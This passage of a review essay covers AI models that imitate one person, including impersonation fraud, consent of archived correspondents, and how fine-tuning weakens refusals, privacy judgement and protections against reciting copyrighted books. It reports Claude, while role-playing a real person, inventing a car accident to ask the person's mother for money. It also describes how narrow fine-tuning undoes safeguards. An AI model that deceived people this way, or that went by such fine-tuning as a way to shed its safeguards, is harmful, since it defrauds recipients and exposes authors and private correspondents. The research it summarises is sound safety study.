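These programs and the friends in the experiments were all looking for an impostor. Wellyanto and colleagues point out that people normally assume a message is from its stated sender, so an imitation that passes a test would probably do better in everyday life. A fraudster who has broken into someone's account can also send messages from the right address and use the account for samples of the owner's writing. With that much material, a general model may be enough, since the imitation of the paper's lead author was built entirely by prompting.

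Developers of general models try to prevent this kind of use, with mixed results. Shi and colleagues found that all the models they tested eventually took part in financial deception while playing a real person. Many refused a direct request to deceive, but asked for money without being told to once the prompt included a payment address. In one chat, Claude told the person's mother about a car accident and a concussion, and asked for help with more than $2,000 in medical bills. Such messages are hard to filter by content because the same text would be harmless if the supposed sender had really had an accident. As with cloned voices, recipients are safer checking with the person through another channel than studying the style of the message.

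### The other people in the archive

A private person's message archive consists largely of other people's writing. Wellyanto and colleagues used an archive of 434,085 messages from 4,637 conversations on six platforms. The lead author had sent 38.9% of the messages, and other people had sent the remaining 265,000 or so. The archive involved 2,949 friends, relatives, colleagues and dates. None of them had explicitly agreed to its use, and some close friends had since died.

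These people may have their secrets revealed as well as their style copied. If a friend told the author about an illness or an affair, a clone that searches the archive for relevant material could repeat it to somebody else. Wellyanto and colleagues removed names and sensitive conversations, kept the raw messages on the author's own device and had a person watch each game, ready to stop it. They saw no leaks, but removing names makes a clone worse at remembering shared events. Shi and colleagues were stricter and excluded messages from anyone who hadn't consented, which protects people better but leaves less to train on.

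Ordinary users of commercial products may take neither precaution. In August 2026, according to Wellyanto and colleagues, OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT read, search and send a user's Apple Messages. The plugin doesn't create a clone, but critics raised the same objection, that the other person in each conversation receives no notice and can't opt out. Someone who confides in a friend by text accepts that the friend will read it, but doesn't thereby agree to let a company's software search it years later.

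Wellyanto and colleagues want messaging platforms to manage consent, because a platform can notify the other person, respect a refusal for a particular conversation and withdraw access later. This would be hard to enforce against a tool like the plugin, which reads a copy of the messages stored on the user's own computer. Asking permission also fails for old archives, because many of the people in them can't be contacted.

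If a friend objects to a clone, what its owner can do depends on how the clone was built. If it uses retrieval, the owner can delete the friend's messages from the searchable archive. If the owner trained an adapter on conversations with the friend, the dependable way to remove the friend's influence is to retrain the adapter without those conversations.

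## Side effects: recall of stored books and weaker safeguards

Fine-tuning a model on one person's work can change how it handles requests unrelated to that person. In experiments, fine-tuned language models have recited long passages from books by other authors, refused fewer harmful requests and revealed private information more readily. These effects are a specific drawback of single-person models only if training on one person's work causes them more than other fine-tuning does.

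### Reciting other people's books

Chat models store parts of the books in their original training data. Developers train the models not to recite those books, and some also filter the output. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether fine-tuning undoes these protections. Tuhin Chakrabarty and Jane Ginsburg worked on both this study and the earlier reader study of imitated novelists.

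As in the reader study, the researchers trained models to turn summaries back into book passages, this time with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. They kept 81 books by 47 authors out of the fine-tuning, then gave the tuned models summaries of passages from those books and collected 100 attempts at each passage. For 30 of the books, they had trained the model on other work by the same author. For the other 51, they had trained it only on work by Haruki Murakami, who wrote none of them.

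Their main measure is coverage, the percentage of a book's words that fall inside a copied run of at least five words. Suppose an entire book consists of this 20-word sentence: "The lamp went out before the storm reached the harbour, and nobody on the boat said a word until morning." One of the model's attempts contains "the lamp went out before the storm broke", which copies seven words in a row, and another contains "nobody on the boat said anything", which copies five. Together they cover 12 of the 20 words, so coverage is 60%, although neither attempt copied more than seven words in a row. If the summary had already contained "nobody on the boat said", those five words wouldn't count, and coverage would be 35%.

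Ordinary GPT-4o reproduced 7.36% of the average book and never copied more than 26 words in a row. Models tuned on the same author's work reproduced 35.24% of the average book, and models tuned on Murakami's work reproduced 48.54%. GPT-4o tuned on Murakami reproduced 54% of *Between the World and Me*, Ta-Nehisi Coates's book about being black in America, and copied 354 consecutive words in one attempt.

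The two averages come from different sets of books, and the Murakami set includes *Twilight*, *The Hunger Games* and other huge bestsellers. Coverage was generally higher for books with more ratings on Goodreads, probably because popular books appear more often in the training data. The higher average for Murakami therefore doesn't mean that his novels bring out more of a writer's text than the writer's own books do.

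Coverage also sounds more alarming than it is, because most of the covered words are in short runs:

| Length of copied run | Share of covered words, same author | Share of covered words, trained on Murakami |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 9 words | 89.8% | 76.6% |
| 10 to 19 words | 6.7% | 11.7% |
| 20 to 49 words | 1.8% | 6.1% |
| 50 words or more | 1.7% | 5.6% |

Multiplying these shares by the average coverage gives a rough estimate of how much text the models copied in long runs. In the Murakami experiment, runs of ten words or more covered about 11% of the average book, and runs of 50 words or more about 3%. In the same-author experiment, the figures were about 4% and 0.6%.

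Some of the short runs are bound to be coincidences. To estimate how many, Liu and colleagues compared books with what the tuned models had written for unrelated books, and found an average coverage of 11.10%. Ordinary GPT-4o reached only 7.36% on the books it was asked to recreate, so part of the increase after tuning probably comes from the models writing more like novelists. Coincidence may account for more than 11.10%, since two descriptions of the same scene will share more phrases than descriptions of different scenes. For Zadie Smith's *On Beauty*, the tuned models reached 25% to 28% coverage without copying more than 19 words in a row. These results are only weak evidence that the models had stored much of the novel.

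The longest runs are too long to be coincidence. One attempt reproduced 467 consecutive words of *The Hunger Games*. In the most extreme case, Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, runs of at least 50 words covered 68.9% of the book. The models had clearly stored large parts of some famous books, but the evidence for many of the others is much weaker.

It would be difficult to use this method to read a book for free, because the researchers made their summaries from the book itself. Each summary was about half the length of the original passage and kept the characters' names and the order of events. Someone without the book would also have no way to tell which of the 100 attempts contained the author's real words. The models copied hardly any more when a summary was closer to the original text, so the wording didn't simply come from the summaries. The researchers didn't test whether a vague request would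 work as well.

### How training on Murakami brings out Coates

A model can't learn 354 words of Coates from Murakami's novels, so the words must already have been in GPT-4o. The researchers found more direct evidence of this in Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model that Meta publishes both before and after chat training. Before chat training, its coverage of the books they tested reached 92%. Chat training reduced coverage to between 10.5% and 24.5%, and fine-tuning on Murakami raised it again to between 49.7% and 80.3%, so chat training had evidently hidden the stored text without removing it. The same thing happened with two French novels, even though the fine-tuning was entirely in English.

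Training on other authors gave similar results to training on Murakami. When the team paired five other authors at random with the books to be recalled, coverage differed from the Murakami results by only about 3% on average. How much text a model reproduced depended mainly on the book being recalled and hardly at all on whose work the model had been trained on.

Training on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, also had about the same effect as training on Murakami, while training on thousands of short machine-written stories had very little. The team attributes the difference to what the model had seen before. Woolf's novels are all over the internet and almost certainly in the original training data, so fine-tuning on them trains the model to reproduce text it has already stored, and it then reproduces other stored books too. The machine-written stories were new to the model,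 so they didn't train it to do this.

This explanation is plausible, but the stories, unlike Woolf's novels, are also simple and written by a model, so training on them may leave the chatbot's style largely intact. A better test would use good unpublished novels by human writers. If training on those also made the model recall other books, the cause would be literary prose in general, not text the model had already seen. The comparison also tested recall of only one book, Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*.

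If the team's explanation is right, a model trained on one person's private emails should recite few books, because those emails were probably not in the original training data. The team did not test this.

Liu and colleagues also argue that the models learned from complete copies of the books, not just extracts on websites. Of the 81 books, 80 appear in at least one of two well-known pirated collections. The team also searched two huge collections of web text for the copied passages and did not find about 90% of those longer than 150 words. That share fell to about 13% when the search ignored capital letters and punctuation. The true share may be lower, since the search missed a passage from Veronica Roth's *Divergent* that was on one of the collected websites with extra formatting. The models could therefore have learned many of the long passages from the web.

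None of the experiments trained a model on many authors together, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of narrowing a model to one person. Its comparisons suggest that narrowing matters little. If training on Murakami, Woolf or a randomly chosen novelist has about the same effect, training on a mix of novels by different authors probably does too. A company that fine-tunes a general writing assistant on thousands of novels should expect the same problem as someone who builds a Murakami model.

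### Why the reader study found so little copying

The Han Kang passage in the reader study copied almost nothing from her books, but this is compatible with the recall study's coverage of 35% or 48%. The reader study's result comes from a single passage, and the team had replaced any that repeated the author's wording. The recall study combined 100 attempts at every passage in a book. An 80,000-word novel has about 200 passages of 400 words, so the total is about 20,000 attempts. A model could write something almost entirely original in nearly every attempt and still cover a large part of the book across all of them.

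The recall study's results for Han Kang are also modest. After training on Murakami, GPT-4o covered 25% of her novel *Human Acts* and never copied more than 15 words in a row. For *The Vegetarian*, which made her famous in English, coverage was 32% and the longest run was 41 words. A single passage in her style is therefore unlikely to contain much of her text. The risk is greater for a bestseller, or for a publisher generating thousands of passages.

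When GPT-4o copied more than 20 consecutive words, 39.9% of the copied passages came from a different part of the book than the scene the user asked for. One passage of Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children*, in which the narrator describes himself as the sum of everything that came before him, appeared in response to 23 different summaries. The copied passages tended to resemble the requested scenes in subject. Someone who checks the output only against the scene they described would miss this copying.

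Liu and colleagues warn that users could therefore publish another writer's sentences without realising it. In these tests, though, the request described a scene from the book and named its author, so the study doesn't show that a model trained on Murakami will insert passages of Atwood when asked for a new scene in Murakami's style.

Filters can catch some of this copying. Google's service sometimes returned an empty response and identified the book that Gemini had started to reproduce, which lowered some of Gemini's scores. But DeepSeek is an open model, so anyone can tune it and run it themselves without a filter. Fine-tuning also leaves the stored text in place, and a stored copy may itself infringe copyright.

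### Role-playing models that refuse less

Chat models also learn to decline requests for help with crimes, violence and other harm. A model's refusal rate is the share of such requests it declines. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Your Po!*, measured how this rate changes when a model learns to play a character. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B separately on 95 characters and gave each version the same 520 harmful requests.

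The average refusal rate fell from 98.46% to 74.78%. Of the 520 requests, the original model failed to refuse about eight, while the characters failed to refuse about 131 on average. The training examples came from a collection meant to teach role-play, not to make the model dangerous.

The characters' refusal rates varied widely. Among ten that the researchers examined closely, Freddy Krueger, the murderer in the *Nightmare on Elm Street* films, refused 23.5% of harmful requests. Gaston, the villain of Disney's *Beauty and the Beast*, refused 44.7%, and a benevolent ruler called Queen Catherine refused 94%.

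Most of the characters are fictional, but one of those ten is the physicist Stephen Hawking. His model refused 88.9%, less than the original model but far more than the villain models. This suggests that imitating a real person can weaken a model's safeguards somewhat. However, this is only one model, and it was trained on answers that a language model had written in Hawking's style. The result is weak evidence of what would happen if someone trained a model on a person's own books or messages.

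The refusal rate is also a crude measure of danger. GPT-4o judged only whether each answer explicitly rejected the request, so an answer that dodged the question with a joke would count as a failure to refuse, just like one that gave accurate instructions for a crime.

The study also does not compare the fine-tuned model with the original model prompted to play the same villain. Role-play prompts can lead a general model to behave badly, as the financial deception in the text-chat experiment showed, so some of the fall in Freddy Krueger's refusal rate might happen without fine-tuning.

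### A partial repair

Zhao and colleagues also developed a training method that preserves more of the safeguards. It estimates whether each training example does more to teach the character or to make the model unsafe. On the riskier examples, it penalises the new model for moving too far from the original model's behaviour. The table shows average refusal rates across ten characters and three sets of harmful requests.

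| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary role-play training | Safer role-play training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.06% | 72.97% | 87.08% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.31% | 81.31% | 91.98% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.10% | 91.44% | 95.15% |

The safer method recovered between about 56% and 82% of what ordinary training had lost, and the models played their characters about as well as before. When the team used it to train LoRA adapters, the models lost only about 1% of their safety performance. The results are encouraging for anyone who wants to build a harmless model of a real person, but the method only helps if builders choose to use it. The largest model tested has only nine billion weights, a tiny fraction of the size of the leading systems.

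The table also shows that the damage depends heavily on the base model. Ordinary role-play training lowered Llama's score by 22 percentage points but Gemma's by less than seven. Two people who train different base models on the same character could end up with very different safeguards.

### Ordinary fine-tuning does it too

A model can lose some of its safeguards without being trained to imitate anyone. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained adapters for two small open models, one from Meta and one from Mistral, on versions of general question-and-answer collections that contained no questions about safety. They tested the models on 440 unsafe requests, which ranged from help with terrorism to medical advice that a model may not be qualified to give.

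In every combination of model and training data, the fine-tuned model fulfilled substantially more of the unsafe requests. This is the closest available evidence on whether narrowing a model is what weakens its safeguards, and it suggests that fine-tuning in general causes the basic problem. It doesn't show whether imitating one person makes the problem worse, because the models and tests differed from those in the role-play study. Settling that would require training copies of the same base model on equal amounts of text from one person, from many people, and from ordinary questions and answers, then giving each copy the same requests.

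The researchers also tried to find out why fine-tuning does this damage. Training the Meta model on its own answers to the training questions did much less harm than training it on answers written by people. Fine-tuning alone therefore doesn't explain the loss, and the new material seems to matter most. This is a problem for single-person models because they are trained to write differently from the general model.

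Random variation in the training and the answers also affects the results. In the most extreme case, the same base model trained on the same data could fulfil 73% or 82% of the unsafe requests. A difference of a few points between two role-playing characters could therefore be due to chance, but the gap of about 70 points between Freddy Krueger and Queen Catherine is much too large for that.

Fraser and colleagues also found that a model can fulfill a request without producing anything harmful. They measured how toxic the models' answers were to requests involving hate speech. Tuning made the Mistral model's answers more toxic on average, and some were extreme. The Meta model fulfilled more requests after tuning, but its answers were barely more toxic, and one answer that counted as fulfilling a request was essentially harmless. Refusal rates are a good way to detect that a model has changed,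 but judging how dangerous it has become requires reading its answers.

People who want a model without safeguards can already remove them deliberately, so a weakened Hawking model gives them little they couldn't get elsewhere. Losing safeguards by accident is more of a problem for well-meaning builders, and Fraser and colleagues think most of them don't know it happens. A fan who shares a model of a favourite author may not realise it will also answer questions the original model would have refused.

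### Private information

Fine-tuning can damage other safeguards besides the refusal of harmful requests. An assistant that can see a user's emails, files and past conversations also has to judge what it may repeat and to whom. It might properly mention the user's illness to their doctor, but not to their employer. Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) found in *Privacy Collapse* that harmless-looking training can ruin this judgement.

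In the first experiment, researchers trained several models on each of two datasets that differed in only one important way. In one, an office assistant asked for permission before using information from the user's emails or files, while in the other it used whatever seemed relevant without asking. Neither dataset contained a privacy violation, and the assistant completed the tasks equally well in both. The researchers then tested the models on 493 unrelated situations in which the models had to decide whether to share something sensitive.

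Models trained on the cautious assistant lost less than 1.5% of their accuracy, while those trained on the assistant that didn't ask lost 70.2% on average. These losses are relative, so a 70.2% loss would take a model from 90% accuracy to about 27%. A separate test of whether models keep information from earlier conversations private showed a smaller average loss of 15%.

The team then fine-tuned two OpenAI models on real datasets. Training on emotional conversations with sympathetic replies reduced accuracy on the 493 situations by 20.4% and 24.3%, and training on customer support conversations reduced it by 17.1% and 18.9%. School maths problems had almost no effect, so fine-tuning, even on a narrow subject, doesn't always weaken a model's handling of privacy.

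Standard safety tests didn't reveal the problem. The models trained on emotional and customer support conversations scored within 2% of the originals on a test of harmful tasks, so a builder who checks only whether a model still refuses harmful requests can't assume it still protects private information. Fraser and colleagues cite a study in which training on the same kind of school maths problems weakened a model's other safeguards, so the reverse may also be possible.

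The results are worrying for clones of private people, although none of these models imitated a particular person. Goel and colleagues found that in the most damaging training conversations, people described their feelings and experiences at length and the assistant responded with sympathy. Years of messages between close friends would contain many similar exchanges.

This is also one of the few cases where researchers have compared fine-tuning directly with prompting. The team put up to 256 examples of an assistant using information freely into a model's prompt, and found no significant loss of privacy. This suggests that imitating a person through prompting avoids a risk that comes with training a model. A prompted clone can still leak secrets if its archive contains them, but its general judgement about privacy should be no worse than the original model's.

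The damage is partly preventable. Removing the worst tenth of the emotional conversations reduced one model's loss from 24.3% to 14.9%. For a clone, however, the same filtering could remove the most personal messages, which may be what makes the imitation convincing.

### When a character's outlook comes along

In all of these experiments, training changed how models behaved in situations it hadn't covered. Models trained on office tasks handled secrets differently elsewhere, and models trained to speak like Freddy Krueger also became willing to answer harmful requests. Fraser and colleagues cite a more surprising example from Jan Betley and others, who trained a model to write insecure computer code. The model then behaved badly on a wide range of questions unrelated to code.

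Goel and colleagues identified the pattern of internal activity in a Llama model that separates answers protecting private information from answers revealing it. They compared this pattern before and after tuning, using the same −1 to 1 similarity score as the voice studies. The pattern changed sharply in the later layers and had largely reversed in the final layer, where the similarity was −0.75. The equivalent pattern for common-sense questions stayed almost the same throughout the model. The analysis covered one small model and 50 situations, but it fits the finding that models can lose their ability to judge what is private while remaining just as capable in other ways.

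In role-playing models, some of the risk may come from the character's style. Zhao and colleagues read the training examples that their method had marked as risky for two characters, Gaston and Hawking. Gaston's risky examples were more abrasive and exaggerated than his others, while Hawking's sounded less like him. Closer imitation seemed to make the model less safe for Gaston but safer for Hawking.

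If this holds for real people, a single-person model's effect on safety would depend on the person. A model of an insult comedian or an extremist would need more careful testing than a model of a patient science teacher, even if both builders used the same method and amount of text. This is still a guess, because the pattern comes from a handful of mostly fictional characters and from machine-written training text.

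The effect of training a model on a novelist's books is harder to predict, because the books contain the voices of murderers, liars and bigots whom the author may despise. Liu and colleagues trained many models on novelists' books but measured only how much text the models copied, so their results don't show whether such a model picks up the outlook of the author, the narrator or the villain.

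## Whether narrowing to one person matters morally

Banning single-person models would leave many of the harms described so far in place, because general models and ordinary fine-tuning can cause them too. If training a model on one person deserves harsher judgement than training it on millions of people, the reason is probably how its maker treats that person.

### What changes when there is one target

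A model trained on one person concentrates its effects on somebody identifiable. If an adapter cost one illustrator $20,000 a year in commissions, few people would dispute that this was worse than 100,000 illustrators each losing 20 cents a year. But the argument that narrowing matters morally also assumes that training on one person is what concentrates the loss. That assumption is weaker, because general models can single people out too. Nicolas Malevé cites a report that Greg Rutkowski's name appeared in more than 400,000 image prompts in 2022.

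The model also competes with that person in particular. A publisher who wanted pictures in Hollie Mengert's style used to have one obvious supplier, and Ogbogu Kalu's model offered another. But competition alone is not wrong, since a young novelist who happens to write like Jhumpa Lahiri can win over some of her readers without wronging her. The argument therefore depends on it being unfair to build a rival out of someone's own work without asking or paying them. It also requires evidence that buyers accept the substitute, and so far there is better evidence about readers' preferences than about lost sales.

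Kalu picked Mengert, whereas the developers of Stable Diffusion gathered pictures in bulk. Someone who singles a person out arguably owes that person a justification. But a program could select an illustrator at random, download 32 of her pictures and train an adapter without any human learning whose work it used. She would lose as much as Mengert did, so deliberate choice doesn't seem to be the source of her complaint. It may still make the maker more blameworthy, especially if the aim is to humiliate someone.

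Asking one person for permission is also easy. This matters morally if people should ask before using someone's work in a way that may hurt that person, unless asking is unreasonably hard. In the University of Michigan's *When AI learns an author’s voice, even experts prefer it*, Paramveer Dhillon, who co-wrote the reader study, calls consent the central ethical issue. Kalu could have emailed Mengert, who would have refused. A general developer would have to contact millions of people, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *Promote the Progress Legalize Learning* (2025) calls such a permission culture "unworkable".

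However, the difficulty of asking for permission is a poor excuse for ignoring people who have already refused. Asking is harder for a general developer than for someone imitating one person, but honouring a refusal is easier. A developer with millions of books can leave out one novelist's and lose almost nothing, as long as she objects before training begins. A builder who wants to imitate that novelist has to give up the whole project.

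Finally, people may mistake the output for the imitated person's own words, which is part of Julia Angwin's complaint about Grammarly. This objection assumes that people have an interest in not having words falsely attributed to them, and that a closer imitation is more likely to be mistaken for the person's own work. If someone publishes the same imitation of Han Kang twice, once labelled as a machine's work and once under her name, only the second wrongs her in this way, so an honest label removes most of this problem for text.

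### Replies from imitation and scale

Artists have long learned by copying their masters, and a human pastiche of Hemingway seems to wrong nobody. Tech Policy Press' *Copyright Law Wasn’t Built for the AI Era. We Need Learnright* (2026) responds that the freedom to learn from others' work depended on the limits of human learning, because nobody could instantly absorb and vary the work of thousands of artists. This objection applies better to general models than to Kalu's, since a student could also study 32 illustrations in an afternoon. The difference is that the student couldn't then give the resulting skill to everyone on the internet.

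Bozenhard (2026), in *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training*, draws a different distinction between people and machines. He proposes that creators have a responsibility for how they use one another's work. A human imitator can explain a borrowing, give credit and accept blame for plagiarism, but a model can't. Bozenhard is replying to the philosopher James McIntyre, who compares websites to galleries that admit visitors but ban photography. McIntyre argues that website owners may similarly block programs that collect training data, and that creators can negotiate for this protection. Bozenhard objects that most artists have little bargaining power over the platforms they depend on for an audience.

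But models have makers, who can explain and defend their choices. Bozenhard answers that responsibility may be spread too widely among a system's developers. That is plausible for a general model, but much less so for an adapter that one student trained in an afternoon. Kalu could explain and defend his choice when asked. This argument gives no reason to judge single-person models more harshly than general ones, because narrowing makes it easier to hold somebody responsible.

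Another reply is that style belongs to nobody. *When Style Becomes Substance* (2026) disputes this for distinctive artists, arguing that a style is a particular combination and arrangement of elements, which the law would protect in a building. But if artists owned their styles, human imitators would be bound too, and a young illustrator who admired Mengert would need a licence to draw like her. Mengert's complaint is stronger if it concerns the use of her pictures and name, because a human admirer can imitate her style without using either.

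Defenders can also argue that a general model prompted with a person's name does much the same as a model trained to imitate that person. This argument is much weaker for people with little work online, because training can create an ability to imitate them that the general model didn't have.

The most serious reply is that broad training may take more in total. *AI Art is Theft* (Goetze, 2024) concludes that image generators involve an unethical theft of artists' labour, without referring to training on one artist. If a general model cost each of 100,000 illustrators $500 a year, the total would be $50 million, or 2,500 times the loss in the earlier example, though each illustrator would lose a fortieth of what the single target lost. Someone who adds up losses should therefore worry more about the general model. Those who give priority to the worst-off person may worry more about the adapter,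 but neither view makes the other practice acceptable.

### One novelist in three places

The arguments can be applied to three cases. A developer could train a general model on a dataset that includes Han Kang's work. A user could then ask that model for a scene in the style of Han Kang. Or somebody could train an adapter on her books alone.

| Argument | General training set | Prompt with her name | Dedicated adapter |
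|---|---|---|---|
| The harm falls on her | Slightly; she shares it with other writers | Yes, one request at a time | Yes, for as long as people use the file |
| The output competes with her in particular | No, with novelists in general | To the extent that the likeness is good | Yes, and more strongly |
| Somebody chose her | No | The user did | The maker did |
| Asking her is feasible | Hard if every author must be asked | Yes, but excessive for one private passage | Yes |
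| Readers may think she wrote it | Unlikely | If someone publishes it as hers | If someone publishes it as hers, and a better likeness helps |

Most of the arguments begin to apply when a user types a particular person's name into a prompt, before anyone trains an adapter. The clearest moral distinction is therefore between learning from many people and targeting one, whether through a prompt that names her or an adapter trained to imitate her.

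The adapter still makes things worse. It is likely to produce a closer likeness, as the tuned models did in the reader study. Its maker also uses her complete works specifically to imitate her, and can give the adapter to thousands of people. A user who pastes all her novels into a prompt does nearly the same, and deserves a similar judgement if the passages are as good and the user sells them. The Foundation for American Innovation's rule, to regulate outputs and not inputs, would also treat those passages alike, but it would not address the harm of distributing a tool that lets other people make more.

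None of this addresses Han Kang's complaint about the general training set. She may have been wronged there too, but she shares that complaint with every other writer whose work is in it.

### Conditions for a permissible duplicate

Philosophers have mostly discussed these questions in terms of digital duplicates. John Danaher and Sven Nyholm (2024), in *The Ethics of Personalised Digital Duplicates*, define these as partial digital recreations of real people that can act at least somewhat independently. They include chatbots, recreated performers and writing assistants that use an academic's own voice. A general chatbot isn't a duplicate, even if it learned from millions of people, because nobody intends it to recreate any of them. Danaher and Nyholm consider a duplicate permissible if it meets five conditions:

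- The person gives informed consent to its creation and continuing use. They know who is copying them and why, and can try the duplicate and veto it before release.
- It has some positive value, however small, that other people could recognise. A fraudster's profit doesn't count.
- Everyone who interacts with it knows that it is a duplicate.
- Somebody takes appropriate steps to reduce the risks.
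- The situation doesn't call for the real person. Sending a duplicate to listen to your spouse every evening would fail.

They expect the risk condition to be the hardest to meet. If scientists could copy a person biologically, they could keep the copy in one place, but a digital duplicate is easy to copy and hard to destroy. Tech Policy Press' *Digital Twins Demand a New Social Contract* would back the conditions with enforceable legal rights and controls on the underlying data.

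Danaher and Nyholm think that the model of Daniel Dennett probably met the five conditions. Dennett had agreed to it, although he called counterfeit people "the most dangerous artifacts in human history" and wanted to outlaw them. An adapter made from Han Kang's books without asking her would fail. But the conditions are sufficient, not necessary, so failing one doesn't prove that a duplicate is wrong. The conditions also don't depend on how the builder made the duplicate, so they apply equally to a prompted clone and a fine-tuned one.

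Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues, including Nyholm (2026), propose a more flexible test in *Ethics of ‘digital duplicates’ or AI simulations of real people*. They weigh harm and proportionality, and let the importance of permission, transparency, authenticity and appropriate access vary between fields such as medicine and entertainment. This suits hard cases better than a checklist does, but leaves builders less certain where the limits are.

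### Wrongs without harm

Some philosophers think copying a person can be wrong even if nobody suffers. Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at face value*, compares making a deepfake to forging a cheque. If a creditor forges the debtor's signature on a cheque for exactly the £50 owed, the debtor loses only what was due, but the creditor has made a payment that only the debtor had the authority to make. In the same way, a deepfake uses someone's face or voice to produce a performance that only they had the authority to give. On this view, a watermark doesn't make a deepfake acceptable, just as admitting to a forgery doesn't excuse it.

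Kirkpatrick thinks it is acceptable to paint or caricature people without their permission, because the artist interprets the subject through their own skill, whereas a deepfake uses the subject's physical features as raw material. The argument doesn't carry over easily to prose, because a new passage in Han Kang's style, labelled as a machine's work, isn't presented as something she wrote. The argument also doesn't depend on training a model on one person, since an instant voice clone usurps the same authority without that training.

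Young (2026), in *"Hollow Pursuits" and the Right Not to Be Simulated*, focuses on interactive copies and takes an example from *Star Trek*. To help with a repair, an engineer has a computer simulate Leah Brahms from her technical records, and he becomes attached to the simulation. The real Brahms is furious when she discovers it. The engineer had a legitimate reason to use her work, but Young argues that permission to know about a person does not include permission to simulate them.

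Young therefore proposes a right not to be simulated, which good enough reasons can override. This right fits a clone built from someone's messages very well, because other people can question the clone, confide in it and form expectations of the real person. The right covers a novelist's adapter only weakly, if at all, because the adapter writes scenes and doesn't stand in for the novelist in conversation.

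### Scholars who trained models on themselves

Most of these objections disappear when people train a model to imitate themselves. In *AUTOGEN*, Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 separately on the scholarly writing of three of the paper's authors, then trained a fourth model on all three authors' work. They used the models to write sections of existing and hypothetical papers. The models' quality varied more than ordinary GPT-3's, but many of their outputs were better in style, overall quality and new ideas. GPT-3 is now several generations old, so the result doesn't show what scholars would gain from the same training today.

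The fourth model was meant to imitate more than one person, but it seems no more or less acceptable than the other three, because everyone whose work it was meant to imitate had agreed. Moral acceptability therefore appears to depend on consent rather than the number of people imitated. In ScienceNews' *Digital doppelgängers may extend lifespan*, Porsdam Mann similarly says that anyone making a personalised language model should always have consent, while acknowledging that there is no consensus on the ethics.

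The author's consent doesn't protect readers and colleagues. *The Impact of AUTOGEN and Similar Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Resnik and Hosseini, 2023) warns that widespread, indiscriminate use of these models could damage the integrity of scholarly writing. Other critics raised concerns about bias, conformity and lower standards. *AUTOGEN and the Ethics of Co-Creation with Personalized LLMs* (Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues, 2024) responds that people should help to craft, select and communicate what the model produces. That addresses careless use, but a scholar who keeps approving familiar-sounding drafts could still become more repetitive.

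### When someone withdraws consent

Danaher and Nyholm would let people withdraw consent at any time and would require new consent for any new use. Young also rejects unlimited permission, and asks what the person authorised, for what purpose and for how long. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can respect a withdrawal by switching the model off. But consent to the public release of an adapter cannot in practice be withdrawn, and the builder should explain this before asking for it.

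Withdrawing permission needn't undo everything done under it. A narrator who changes their mind after a publisher has released ten audiobooks in their cloned voice has a strong claim to prevent an eleventh. Their claim to have the first ten destroyed is weaker, because the publisher and listeners relied on the original permission.

Some people lose the ability to withdraw consent. *Non-death loss and GenAI* discusses bots for caregivers that recreate a living person as they were before an illness changed them. It recommends consent from both people and regular reassessment. Someone who agreed while healthy might later be distressed to hear their former self, and that distress should count even if they can no longer formally revoke the agreement.

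### Models of the dead

A dead author loses no income, so the argument from competition applies mainly to heirs and living rivals. The risk of false attribution is greater, because a dead author can't deny having written something. Danaher and Nyholm recommend getting consent before death. Without it, they suggest waiting perhaps 70 years, by analogy with copyright, with possible exceptions such as research on public figures. After that, they would allow even a model of John Stuart Mill that argues for tyranny, though they think a decent person would avoid making one.

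Zhang (2025), in *Preservation vs. Fabrication*, accepts AI that helps to realise a dead artist's verifiable intentions, but not AI that fabricates new works. This might allow a model to finish a novel from the artist's detailed outline, but not to write an extra novel in the same style. The distinction is hard to apply when an outline settles the plot but leaves every sentence to the model. It also seems too strict for an openly labelled experiment with a long-dead writer, which deceives nobody and takes nothing from the writer.

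*Digital Doppelgängers, Grief Bots, and Transformational Challenges* (Kelley and Blumenthal-Barby, 2025) mentions Sun Kai, who talks every day with an avatar of his dead mother. For a private memorial like this, the main questions are what she would have wanted and whether the conversations help him. Accuracy matters far more when a duplicate acts as a witness. *Digital Dybbuks and virtual Golems* (Kozlovski and Makhortykh, 2025) examines duplicates in Holocaust testimony, where an invented but plausible memory could mislead listeners about history and attribute false statements to a survivor.

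### Private use, parody and research

Young thinks that building a convincing simulation of a colleague, talking to it once in private and then deleting it would be a weak wrong that other reasons could easily outweigh. Kirkpatrick judges a secret pornographic deepfake more harshly, even if nobody else could ever discover it, but concedes that people's intuitions about such cases conflict. Danaher and Nyholm compare a duplicate of one's boss with a picture of the boss used as a dartboard. They still want consent for the duplicate, because it requires more personal data and may not stay private.

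Privately imitating a novelist's style looks much more innocent. A fan who trains an adapter on books they own and reads the results at home doesn't intrude on the author's personal life or mislead anybody. The objection that the author should be paid for the use of their work still applies, but this is much less serious than selling the adapter.

Parody is a harder case for Kirkpatrick. A cartoonist may mock a prime minister without permission, but a clearly labelled sketch using the prime minister's cloned face and voice would still count as a simulation. It seems excessive to treat the sketch as wrong because of how the comedian made it when an impressionist could perform the same jokes. Young's approach handles this better because it takes into account both the interest in satire and whether the audience will attribute the words to the target.

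Research can justify imitations that would be objectionable as products, if the researchers don't release them. Chakrabarty and Dhillon don't plan to release their tuned models, and say they don't advocate training on copyrighted books. *FAVoR* (2026), a study of author style, also withholds its author-specific adapters and warns against treating public availability as blanket consent. *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation* (2026) recommends watermarks and restrictions on imitating living authors without their consent.

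These precautions limit the damage to an author, but they don't give the author a say. The team that imitated Dennett asked him first. Requiring every author's permission could distort a study of how easily AI can imitate writers, because those with the most to lose might refuse. That is a reason to allow some research without permission, provided that only the researchers can use the models.

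## Copyright and training on one author or artist

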